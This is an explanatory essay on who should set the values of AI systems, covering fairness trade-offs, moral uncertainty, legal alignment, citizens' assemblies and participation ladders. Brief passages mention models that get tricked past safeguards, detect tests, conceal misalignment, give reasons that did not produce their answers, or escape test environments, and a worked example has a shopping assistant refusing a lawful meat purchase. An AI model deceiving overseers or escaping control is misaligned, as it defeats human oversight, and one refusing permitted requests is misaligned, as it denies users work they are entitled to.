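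On this view, people should say which results they want and let a program work out how to get them. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) shows how this could work for a public defender's office that wants to pay for clients' rides to court in Santa Clara County, California. Missing a hearing can lead to arrest and weeks or months in jail. The obvious policy, offering rides where each dollar prevents the most missed hearings, favours clients who live near the courthouse. Suppose a ride costs $10 for a nearby client with a 10 per cent chance of missing the hearing, and $40 for a distant client with a 20 per cent chance. If everyone who gets a ride attends, spending $40 prevents, on average, 0.4 missed hearings among nearby clients and 0.2 among distant ones.

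The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. In a simulation based on the office's records, with a budget of about $80,000, the obvious policy spent an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let a policymaker put a price, λ, on such gaps:

score of a policy = value of the rides and attended hearings − λ × (gap between a group's average spending and everyone's), added up over the groups

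If λ is zero, nearby clients get most of the rides. Raising λ moves money to distant clients but leads to more missed hearings. The program can find the highest-scoring policy for any given λ.

The program can't choose λ, though. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say their method adopts the preferences of a "social planner", unlike fair-division methods, which try to reconcile the preferences of the people who share the goods. Looking at consequences makes the value choice easier to see, but somebody still has to make it. The outcome also depends on which policies the planner considers. A client might think the real problem is that judges jail people for missing a hearing. The paper mentions discouraging this as an alternative, but a program for allocating rides can't recommend it, whatever the value of λ.

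Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept much of this, since they call fairness a policy objective rather than a technical problem. They also compare diabetes screening with college admissions. People broadly agree on what a good screening policy would do because there are enough tests for everyone, so doctors and statisticians can reasonably design one without asking the public to rank its aims. The court rides are more like college admissions, where places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh preparation and diversity.

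### Safety before values

A more urgent objection is that nobody can yet make advanced AI systems follow rules reliably, so it hardly matters whose rules they are. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the problem he considered so difficult was how to build a very powerful AI and have anyone survive, rather than how an AI should handle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that current alignment methods have had mixed results. Users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models sometimes recognise when they are being tested or conceal that they are misaligned.

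The objection has force because an hour of work on reliability could easily be worth more than an hour of debate about values. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of following its rules, and the result is worth 100 if it follows good rules, 80 if it follows mediocre rules and −1,000 if it follows none. Replacing mediocre rules with good ones adds 0.5 × 20 = 10. Keeping the mediocre rules but raising the chance that the system follows them by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 1,080 = 10.8.

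This is a good reason to spend a lot on technical safety, but not to put off every question of value, because the engineers and the members of an assembly would mostly be different people. When a system already does roughly what its developers specified, better rules can also add more than further reliability. At a q of 99 per cent, they add 19.8, nearly twice as much as another point of reliability. Amsterdam's Smart Check was probably such a system, since most of the dispute was about what the city wanted it to do.

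The objection also leaves out the decision whether to build the system at all. With good rules, the project in this example is better than doing nothing only if q is above about 91 per cent. But a developer who received the whole gain and bore a tenth of the loss would break even at 50 per cent. Going ahead at 60 per cent would be good for the developer and very bad for everyone else. Engineers have to estimate q, but the people who would suffer from a failure have a strong claim to help decide how high it must be before the project goes ahead. If safety comes first, this should be one of the first questions they are asked.

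### Moral experts and moral uncertainty

Moral experts wouldn't have to prove a contested rule correct if people had good reason to trust their judgement. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare this to accepting an airline pilot's decisions, but they think moral expertise is much harder to identify.

An early program called MedEthEx shows the difficulty of leaving moral judgements to experts. A medical ethicist scored possible responses to a case, such as a patient refusing treatment, by how well they respected the patient's autonomy, avoided harm, did good and served justice, and then said which response was right. The program learned a rule that reproduced these verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so somebody had to choose one. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can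 show who is right, but there is no such test for moral judgements. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that moral philosophers are more likely to be right because they know the arguments and have time to think about them. But they still disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality.

A developer might avoid choosing an expert by averaging over several moral views, as in the calculation for the chatbot's cut-off. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill and the philosophers Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least when moral theories can be compared. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. You multiply it by your confidence in the theory, add up the results for all the theories, and pick the option with the highest total. For the shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat, the figures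 might be:

| Theory | Confidence | Buy the meat | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is seriously wrong | 20% | −100 | 0 |
| Eating meat is fine, and customers should get what they ask for | 80% | +10 | 0 |

Buying the meat has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12, and refusing has 0, so the assistant should refuse, even though its developer is 80 per cent confident that eating meat is not wrong. Buying would be the better choice only if the developer were less than about 9 per cent confident in the first theory. This reasoning can be sensible, because even a small chance of doing something terrible matters, and a simple majority vote ignores how much is at stake on each side.

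However, as with the cut-off, the result depends on how the developer puts the two theories on one scale. If the first figure were −30, the total would be +2 and the assistant would buy the meat. When theories can't be compared, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling them so that each has the same spread of values. With only two options and two theories, the theory in which you have more confidence then always determines the choice, so the assistant would again buy the meat. Without rescaling, an unlikely theory can determine the result. A theory that deserves 1 per cent confidence and gives buying meat a value of −10,000 would contribute −100 to the total, far more than the pleasure of a steak could offset.

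The method can help a developer decide conscientiously, but a customer could still ask why the developer's 20 per cent should count for more than their own. Members of an assembly could also use it to examine their views. As with the ethicists, the method is more useful for advising whoever decides than for showing who should decide.

### Himmelreich's five objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doesn't think AI should escape democratic control, but he rejects the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to broader and deeper participation:

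1. It rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create a need for legitimacy that participation would meet.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing institutions.
3. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so it misses some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

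*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains the first objection. Participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. It could be justified where people are coerced, where their lives are pervasively affected, or where they are involved in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these conditions, since an algorithm in a court is coercive because courts are coercive, and its wider effects come from the society around it.

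Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that this may be true of a single application, but people can't opt out of AI as a whole when hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They add that no one can neatly separate the technology's effects from society's, because developers build values into a system when they design it, for example when they define "fair". They are right about design, but people's inability to opt out of AI doesn't by itself justify public participation in designing each system. People can't opt out of electricity or accounting software either, and hardly anyone wants an assembly for each accounting package. The argument does support democratic control over where hospitals and courts may use AI, which a parliament could provide. Public participation in one system's design would need a justification specific to that system.

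The Amsterdam case supports both sides of the redundancy objection. The city already had an elected council that could have chosen the fairness measure, but officials only kept it informed. A new citizens' assembly might have filled the gap, but a cheaper option, requiring the council to vote on such choices, might have done so too. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) raises a harder problem for existing institutions, because AI also affects democratic processes. This matters little for a welfare model. But if an algorithm selects the political news that voters see, politicians who owe their seats partly to that algorithm may be poorly placed to control it.

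The time that participation takes is a serious problem. If 100 people meet for four days, they give up 400 days between them, so a city that did this for 50 algorithms would need 20,000 days. People with secure jobs and free evenings would find it easiest to attend. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is demanding. They want representatives of the people affected, rather than everybody, to take part and have real decision-making power. This would take less time, but a city would still have to save deliberation for the systems that matter most.

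People may well concentrate on the harms they know and miss others, but specialists do this too. Amsterdam's analysts, for example, left parents out of their bias tests. Moral short-sightedness is therefore a reason to have several kinds of people check a system, which is more or less what supporters of participation want.

Himmelreich's last objection, according to Maas and Moreno Inglés, is that democracy as an idea is not well equipped to respond to injustice and oppression. He is partly right. Someone who has wrongly lost her benefits needs the money back, and probably a lawyer, more than a place in a design workshop. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation without legal backing does not shift power, and they also want to explore different ways of owning AI. But legal help usually comes after the harm, and the people at risk can sometimes warn of it beforehand.

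Himmelreich concludes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". His answer is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Schuster and Kilov propose something similar, based on how people accept decisions by unelected public health officials and car designers. They think such decisions are acceptable when elected bodies oversee the people who make them and those people can give reasonable justifications that others can contest, but that neither condition is enough by itself.

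In Amsterdam, this might have meant that the council chose the fairness measure, the department published its reasons and applicants could challenge a flag. This arrangement would be harder to apply to a language model that makes the decisions itself, because the reasons it gives might not be the ones that produced its answer. Schuster and Kilov want AI systems to resemble a wise judge rather than a clever lawyer who finds a justification afterwards. Until developers can check whether a model's stated reasons produced its decision, publishing those reasons may give people little to contest.

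In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common objections to democratizing AI as misconceptions, but accept that it may have drawbacks. They therefore disagree with Himmelreich more about how much of the work ordinary people should do themselves than about whether AI should be accountable to the public.

### Professions, insurers and buyers

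Existing institutions include more than governments. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that governance should sit with those who have the relevant knowledge. Oncologists learn how an AI tool performs in cancer care by using it, so a central regulator cannot know this beforehand. If the tool is unsafe, a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on it, an insurer can charge them more, and a hospital can buy a different one, all without a new law. By contrast, participatory design sessions usually attract "activists, academics, and professionals in the participation industry".

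Leaving decisions to a profession works best where its members know a lot and want roughly what the people they serve want. Those interests can conflict. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that taxi drivers might declare driverless cars unsafe when they are really worried about their jobs. Existing institutions may also fail to protect welfare applicants, who have no licensing body or insurer to defend them.

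A Cosmos Institute essay draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had successfully shared fisheries, forests and water, some for centuries. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource and bore the consequences made the rules. In cancer care, those people would include patients. The essay leaves some problems to states, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

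Organised groups can distort public deliberation too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to ignore how factions compete for power. A company or campaign group can try to influence which experts an assembly hears. But companies also lobby legislators and sit on the committees that write technical standards, so leaving decisions to existing institutions doesn't avoid the problem.

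### Values already in the law

Legislatures and courts have settled many conflicts between values, and in a democracy they have done so by procedures that most people accept. Kolt and colleagues propose "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow the legal rules that would bind a person in the same position. For example, an assistant wouldn't commit fraud when selling a product or breach copyright when building a website. Legal alignment differs from regulating AI companies because the law would guide the system's own behavior.

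Kolt and colleagues also suggest using legal methods of interpretation where no rule clearly applies. Courts have long applied phrases such as "reasonable care" to new situations, and their methods could help with principles too vague to guide a chatbot.

A developer who does this has far fewer choices to make, and questions such as whether an assistant may forge a signature don't need a citizens' assembly. But Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", and they list many decisions it leaves open. One is whose law applies. New York lets people record their own phone calls without telling the other person, while California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree. If a New Yorker asks an assistant to record a call with a Californian, somebody has to decide which rule it follows. Developers also have to choose between following a rule's exact wording and following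 its purpose, and decide how sure an assistant must be that an action is legal. Many crimes also require intent, and it is unclear what would count as intent in a program.

The law also leaves people free to do many things that others think wrong. A chatbot with a 1 per cent cut-off and one with a 10 per cent cut-off would probably both be legal in most countries. If the law doesn't cover a question, a developer can't settle it by following the law. A law written by a dictator may also not reflect the public's values at all. Kolt and colleagues' argument is strongest where a legitimate legislature has considered the question fairly recently. A developer who asked a small panel to decide such a question again would have to explain why the panel's answer should replace the legislature's.

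### When most people are wrong

Majorities have supported slavery, segregation and the persecution of minorities, so giving people more control could make an AI system less just. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that assumes the majority holds the true values and pushes everyone else to go along.

Asking more people doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. Schuster and Kilov compare this to training a program to recognise faces. If the people who label the photographs come from a country with little Australian news, they may not recognise the former prime minister Kevin Rudd, and hiring more of them won't fix the program. Similarly, people in a culture that glorifies youth might be wrong to think a self-driving car should endanger the old to save the young.

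Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, conclude that developers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences. Users often reward a model for agreeing with them when it should have corrected them. Where bribery is common, an assistant that follows local preferences might help people arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to be competent while meeting fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond those standards, people could still disagree about values and make different trade-offs.

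A floor of minimum requirements is a good idea, and most democracies already have something like it in constitutional rights that an ordinary majority can't remove. An assembly could work within the same limits. But someone has to write and interpret the requirements, and a requirement to follow the law offers little protection if an unjust majority wrote the law. The requirements can also conflict, as when the European "right to be forgotten" obliges a system to leave out true information. Kazeev and Phan propose a reasonable compromise, itself a value judgement, that would allow the omission, preferably with a notice, but not a false statement.

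They also argue mainly against relying on the approval people give in the moment. They think that people, on reflection, want an AI that is accurate rather than flattering. If so, that is a reason to ask people to reflect before they decide, as deliberation is meant to do. Reflection may not remove a deep prejudice, but specialists have prejudices too. In the early twentieth century, many leading biologists supported eugenics. The danger of unjust majorities is therefore a reason to limit what anyone can decide, including experts.

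### Speed and secrecy

A developer might release several new models while an assembly was still hearing from its experts. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024) say in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* that AI's opacity, changeability and the resources it requires hinder meaningful public participation. Some decisions clearly can't wait. If a model is breaking out of its test environment, an engineer should stop it without asking anyone.

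But value judgements often outlast the systems they apply to. Suppose a panel decides that helping a poisoner is 19 times as bad as turning away a harmless person. The chatbot should then refuse when the estimated chance that the user is a poisoner exceeds 5 per cent, and that cut-off stays the same when engineers replace the classifier with a better one. The new classifier may refuse different people, but the panel doesn't have to meet again unless its members have reason to change the ratio. A panel can also decide in advance who may act in an emergency and when that person has to justify the decision. Consultation isn't always slow, either. Amsterdam's Participation Council gave its advice after three meetings.

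The objection is more convincing when a model gains an ability that nobody had considered. There may be no earlier decision that covers it, so the developer or a regulator has to act first. The public can review a temporary restriction later, but it can't take back a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

Secrecy is a different problem, because some facts would be dangerous to disclose. If a developer showed a panel every known weakness in its security, one careless member could help a thief. If a welfare office published its exact screening rules, they would be easier to evade. But the panel usually doesn't need this information. To judge whether a 0.1 per cent chance of escape is acceptable, people need to know what an escape could do, where the estimate comes from and how uncertain it is, but not how to carry out an escape.

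When the details do matter, a small group can examine them in confidence, as parliamentary committees do with intelligence. Everyone else has to trust that group and whoever writes the public summary. "Engineers estimate the risk at one in a thousand" and "engineers found two ways out and closed both" could describe the same system but lead a panel to different conclusions. Someone independent of the developer should write the summary, or at least check it. If the developer won't allow this, the public cannot judge whether the secrecy protects people or the company.

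### Dividing the work between the public and experts

The usual way to combine public and expert judgement is for the public to set the aims and acceptable risks while experts find the best way to achieve those aims within those limits. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defended this kind of division for government in general in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). For the court rides, the public would choose how much unequal spending matters and the program would work out who gets a ride.

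Steingrüber and Baum describe other ways to divide the work between the public and experts. Deciding how an AI should behave involves identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. The public could do some of these steps and experts the others. They could also share a step, with the public listing reasons and experts adding any that are missing or vetoing some. Or experts could decide certain kinds of cases and the public the rest.

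Aims and means are hard to separate. People can't sensibly say how much they care about equal spending on rides to court until they know the trade-offs. Someone might want complete equality until she learns that it would lead to 30 more missed hearings, or might want it more after seeing how large the spending gap is. Experts therefore have to work out some options before the public can choose an aim, and their selection influences that choice.

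An aim set by the public can also leave experts to decide who gets hurt. Suppose the public allows the chatbot to refuse one harmless request in 100. Of 10,000 harmless requests, 200 come from nurses asking about drug doses. Engineers could meet the target by refusing 100 of the nurses' requests and nobody else's, which would leave half of the nurses' questions unanswered.

Similar choices arise when specialists summarise what people want. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montreal on AI-generated images of inclusive public spaces. The project reduced 634 concepts from the communities to six criteria. Some reduction was necessary, because nobody could compare thousands of images on 634 scales. But if someone groups "well lit at night" and "free of police cameras" under "safety", for example, the results may no longer show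 that people disagree about cameras.

Mushkani then used people's comparisons of images to adjust an image generator. At a workshop, 700 judgements favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. An engineer could accurately report that the adjusted model won 70 per cent of the judgements that expressed a preference, or that it won only a third of all judgements. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as information about what remains unsettled, and thinks people should discuss them further instead of forcing them into a single score.

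A workable rule might be that experts bring a decision back to the public when the options would burden different people, or when they would have to guess what the public meant. They could settle it themselves when one option is better for everybody, or when the choice makes no real difference to anyone outside the project. For the chatbot, engineers could choose the programming language but would have to report that nurses were getting most of the refusals.

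Experts may not notice when they have made such a choice, so someone outside the team has to be able to look at their work and object. But engineers make hundreds of small choices on a project, and a panel that insisted on approving them all would be taking over engineering work it is less trained to do.

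## Choosing who takes part and how much power they have

If engineers bring a decision back to the public, somebody has to decide who the public is. For a welfare model, it could be the people who apply for benefits, everyone who lives in the city, or everyone whose taxes pay for the benefits. These groups might choose differently, and a vote can't settle which group should decide, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

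### Everyone affected, or everyone subject to the decision

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, who edited the collection *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024), give the example of a fictional Texan whose geo-engineering project affects the whole world. On this principle, people everywhere should have a say in the project, including those who can't vote in Texas or the United States.

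Under the all-subjected principle, only people who are subject to a decision should have a say in it. Valentini (2024) points out in *Who Should Decide?* that people can be subject to a decision in two senses. The decision-maker might force them to do something by threatening sanctions, or might issue commands that people generally treat as authoritative.

A city's welfare model affects applicants, their children, landlords waiting for rent, caseworkers and taxpayers. It also affects people who need help but don't apply because they fear an investigation, and who would therefore be missing from any list of applicants. The people subject to the model are mainly the applicants, who have to hand over their bank records or risk losing their benefits. Taxpayers are subject to the tax laws but not to the model. Some applicants may be foreigners who moved to the city too recently to vote there.

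The two principles differ even more in whom they include when a chatbot is used worldwide. Its cut-off could affect practically anyone, since anyone could be a poisoner's victim. But hardly anyone is subject to it, because a developer doesn't threaten anyone by refusing to answer a question, and most users can switch to another chatbot. Since the victim isn't subject to the cut-off, the all-subjected principle would exclude the person with the most to lose, which is a strong reason not to rely on it alone here.

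One problem with the all-affected principle, which the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, is that who is affected depends on what people decide. A library's users, for example, might have a stake in a city's model only if somebody proposes closing the library to pay for it. Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to including everyone in every decision.

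Being affected also doesn't always give someone a right to decide. Valentini borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may care a great deal about whom someone marries but gets no vote on it. Job candidates don't sit on the committee that chooses between them either. Valentini thinks people's interests often bear on what decision-makers should consider rather than on who they should be, and doubts that any general principle can settle who should decide, because that depends on which values are at stake and which arrangement would serve them best. The political theorist Eva Erman defends applying a version of the all-affected principle to decisions in general and a version of the all-subjected principle to coercive ones.

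A city could give different groups different kinds of influence, such as a hearing for taxpayers and seats on a panel for applicants. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest giving groups different weights at different stages of a system's development, and letting a deliberative council advised by experts set the weights. An existing authority would still have to choose that council first and defend its choice.

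For the chatbot, even a fair lottery would look strange to many people. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 350 from India and China and two from the Netherlands. A sample of the chatbot's users would leave out people in countries where it isn't available, even though someone could still use it to harm them. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that giving stakeholders real power is much more demanding for a system with ChatGPT's reach than for one with a narrow medical use. A developer could reduce the task by letting each user decide matters such as how blunt the chatbot is, and asking a worldwide panel only about rules that protect people other than the user.

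### A sample of the public or a panel of the people affected

The city might have to choose between a random sample of its residents and a panel of people who claim benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain to study how much two such groups differ.

In the first two surveys, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. They gave a number from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half the participants answered for themselves, and the rest guessed how the other group would answer.

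| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less claimants favoured the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' support for the AI | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' support | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

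In Britain, Dong and colleagues paid people an extra 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated how keen claimants were on AI. It made no detectable difference whether they had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to become one. So a city can't assume that sympathetic members of a general panel will speak accurately for claimants.

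The gaps are small, about six points out of 100, but an average can hide them almost completely. Of the Americans who answered for themselves, 21 per cent claimed benefits, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that followed public opinion would mostly be following the views of people who will never use the system.

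In a third experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about as much weight to errors as non-claimants did, but only about half as much to speed. A city that advertises quicker decisions may therefore be offering claimants something they want less than others think. In this experiment, claimants also misjudged how important accuracy was to non-claimants by eight points, about as far off as non-claimants were in their worst guess. So the evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence that claimants understand the other group better.

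The first two surveys date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and people's views of AI may have changed since. The participants also answered alone, about imaginary programs that were never more accurate than the public servants. A panel that had questioned experts for a weekend might think differently. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of the study, reports the researchers' call for vulnerable groups to take part in developing such systems. But a government could learn what claimants prefer by surveying them separately, so the results don't show that claimants need any power over the decision. Whether they do depends on arguments about coercion, domination and fair treatment.

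A panel of claimants is probably better at finding harms, because its members know what a delayed payment does to a household. A panel drawn from the general public is better suited to dividing burdens between groups, since claimants might give too little weight to the cost to taxpayers, and taxpayers might give too little weight to needless home visits. A city can use both, with claimants identifying the problems and proposing options before the general panel chooses between them. Claimants also disagree among themselves. Someone who had a needless visit from an investigator may want fewer checks, while someone who fell into debt after an overpayment may want more.

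### Drawing lots without losing small groups

A lottery stops the organisers of a citizens' assembly from picking their friends, and it stops keenly interested people from taking every seat. But it can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up a share g of the population, the chance that a random panel of n people includes none of its members is:

(1 − g)ⁿ

If a panel of 100 is chosen at random, a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population has about a 5 per cent chance of having no seat (0.97¹⁰⁰). For a 1 per cent group, the chance is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). On a panel of 15, the 3 per cent group would have no seat 63 per cent of the time. Organisers would need a panel of about 300 to reduce the 1 per cent group's chance of having no seat to 5 per cent.

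Most people also turn the invitation down. Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the British Parliament commissioned in 2019, sent letters to 30,000 households and heard back from about 6 per cent. Organisers usually use stratified selection to deal with both problems. They ask volunteers for details such as age, education and district, and set the number of seats for each category to match the population. Then they draw lots among the volunteers until every category has the right number. A group that makes up 3 per cent of the population is then guaranteed three of 100 seats, as long as enough of its members volunteer.

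Organisers can match a panel to the population only on the characteristics they ask about, and can't match every combination of those. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education, five districts and a yes-or-no question about claiming benefits make 240 combinations, far more than the seats on a 100-person panel. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of claimants without including one woman who claims benefits. The claimants who volunteer may also have more confidence or free time than those who ignored the invitation.

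Three seats may still be too few. If the 100 members talk in ten groups of ten, at least seven groups will have no claimant. Organisers could instead reserve 30 seats for claimants and put three in each group, but the panel would then no longer mirror the city, which matters when it votes. Suppose 24 of the 30 claimants and 28 of the other 70 members oppose the model. The panel rejects it by 52 votes to 48. But if claimants are 3 per cent of the city and the organisers weight the votes to match, only about 41 per cent oppose it. The organisers should say before the vote which result will count. They could also publish the two groups' votes separately, so that whoever makes the final decision can't hide the claimants' objections in an average.

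### From seats to power

Taking part is worth little if nobody has to listen to the participants. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sets out eight levels of power that citizens can have. Arnstein had advised Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and thought officials were using "participation" to mean very different things.

On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people's support or "cure" them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can hear and speak but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, in which citizens and officials share decisions; delegated power, in which citizens have the main say over a programme; and citizen control.

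The number of seats a group holds is a poor guide to its rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation. In Philadelphia, residents had five of the 11 seats on the policy-making committee, but no plan could go to the city council until their organisation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. They also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own organisers and planners. In New Haven, residents had 11 of 21 seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. Arnstein put Philadelphia at partnership and New Haven one rung higher, though both city councils kept a final veto. A minority with a veto and its own experts may well achieve more than a narrow majority that depends on the city's experts.

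Arnstein also showed how officials can control people's answers by controlling the options. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women didn't know what else they could have. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said there might really be 150 rungs. Arnstein also took seriously the objections that community control can cost more and let opportunists take over, so the ladder isn't simply a scale from bad to good. For example, citizen control would be a poor way to choose the software that isolates a dangerous model.

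Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, separate several things that a single ladder combines. They ask about four dimensions of a project:

- Goals: why do the organisers want people to take part?
- Scope: which decisions can participants influence?
- Participants: who takes part, and who chose them?
- Methods: do people fill in a survey, discuss options or design something together?

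On each dimension, a project can consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. Delgado and colleagues applied these categories to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, including its inputs, objective or decision thresholds. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 met them only once. One interviewee said "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing.

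By this standard, asking welfare applicants about a form's layout would count as participation, and so would asking them to choose the fairness measure. This difference in scope is easy to miss if a city reports only how many people attended.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, focus on how much power an organisation has given up. Their Democracy Levels framework, which borrows its form from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, has six levels. For the chatbot's cut-off, they might look like this:

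| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company sets the cut-off |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel asks for a stricter cut-off, and the company decides what that means |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel chooses 5 per cent, which takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company has to use 5 per cent if it is legal and feasible |
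| 4 | Starts automatically | A new panel with binding power meets whenever the company is about to release a new model |
| 5 | Governs the process | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and judged principles for a chatbot, at about level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which was not designed to represent the public, reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts but only level 1 when it advises on general policy. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but are also at level 1, so in these examples Meta gave the most power to the less representative body.

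People can have a high level of participation in a very small decision. A binding vote on how politely the chatbot refuses would matter less to a poisoner's victim than good advice on the cut-off. So it makes sense to ask Delgado and colleagues' question about scope before asking about the level.

Ovadya and colleagues don't think every decision should move up the levels. They see a stronger case for moving up when a decision burdens third parties, when people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. They also warn that if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, making their decision binding could commit an organisation to a mistake. For a first attempt, level 2 is often a reasonable choice. The panel's decision has to be precise enough for engineers to act on, and the company has to say beforehand how it could reject or change it.

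### What each format costs and suits

Organisers also have to choose how people will meet. In a design workshop, a small group works through a system or its effects in detail. Mushkani had 12 people in Montreal judge 20 streets from 60 viewpoints, and later interviewed 28 residents, who then rated and ranked street images. Small-group discussion brought people closer together on some criteria but not others. Participants agreed more about visible features than about whether a street was inclusive.

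A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, starts with a survey of a random sample. The participants then discuss the issues, question experts and take the survey again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't have to agree on recommendations. An online consultation may be open to anyone or limited to a recruited sample.

| Format | Example | Cost | Questions it suits |
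|---|---|---|---|
| Design workshop | 28 Montreal residents, in interviews and group sessions | Mostly staff time and payments to participants | What have the developers overlooked? |
| Citizens' assembly | Climate Assembly UK: 108 people over six weekends in 2020 | About £520,000 | Which trade-off should we make, and why? |
| Deliberative poll | America in One Room: more than 500 voters over four days in 2019 | Travel and hotels for everyone, unless they meet online | Which option do people prefer once they know more? |
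| Online consultation | European Commission on AI: 1,215 responses in about four months in 2020 | Little for each response | What objections and evidence are there? |
| Elected body | Amsterdam's city council: 45 members | Salaries the public already pays | Should this be allowed, and what should pay for it? |

Climate Assembly UK cost about £4,800 per member. Dong and colleagues paid each of their British participants £1.60, or about £2,300 in total before bonuses. At that rate, the assembly's budget would have paid for answers from 325,000 people. But someone who spends a few minutes on a survey can't question an expert or suggest an option that isn't listed. If a company wants to know whether users find refusals annoying, a survey is enough. Deciding how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one poisoning takes more thought, and an assembly may be worth its price if the answer will affect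 millions of conversations.

Climate Assembly UK cost more than Amsterdam's entire Smart Check project, so a citizens' assembly on that scale would rarely be worth the money for one city's software. A city with a model like Smart Check would do better with a few paid workshops for claimants and a vote in the elected council. Elected bodies can make binding law and weigh a model against other uses of the money, but they can be slow. The European Union took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law.

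Open consultations are cheap partly because people decide for themselves whether to take part. A company with a policy department will find the form more easily than someone worried about her rent, so the number of responses on each side is a poor measure of public opinion. A single good objection can still be useful, whoever sends it.

Governments have plenty of experience with panels chosen by lot. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 representative deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023. The count is good evidence that organisers can run such panels in many places, but it doesn't show how often the panels made better decisions than officials would have.

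### Whether people can say no

Bachmann and colleagues say the first decision is whether to build the system at all, but participants seldom get to make it. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let people rule out AI. This may be partly because the researchers searched for papers describing the design of an AI system, and a project that people had stopped at the start would probably never have produced one. But several interviewees said that they could discuss only how to use AI, because their organisation had already decided to use it.

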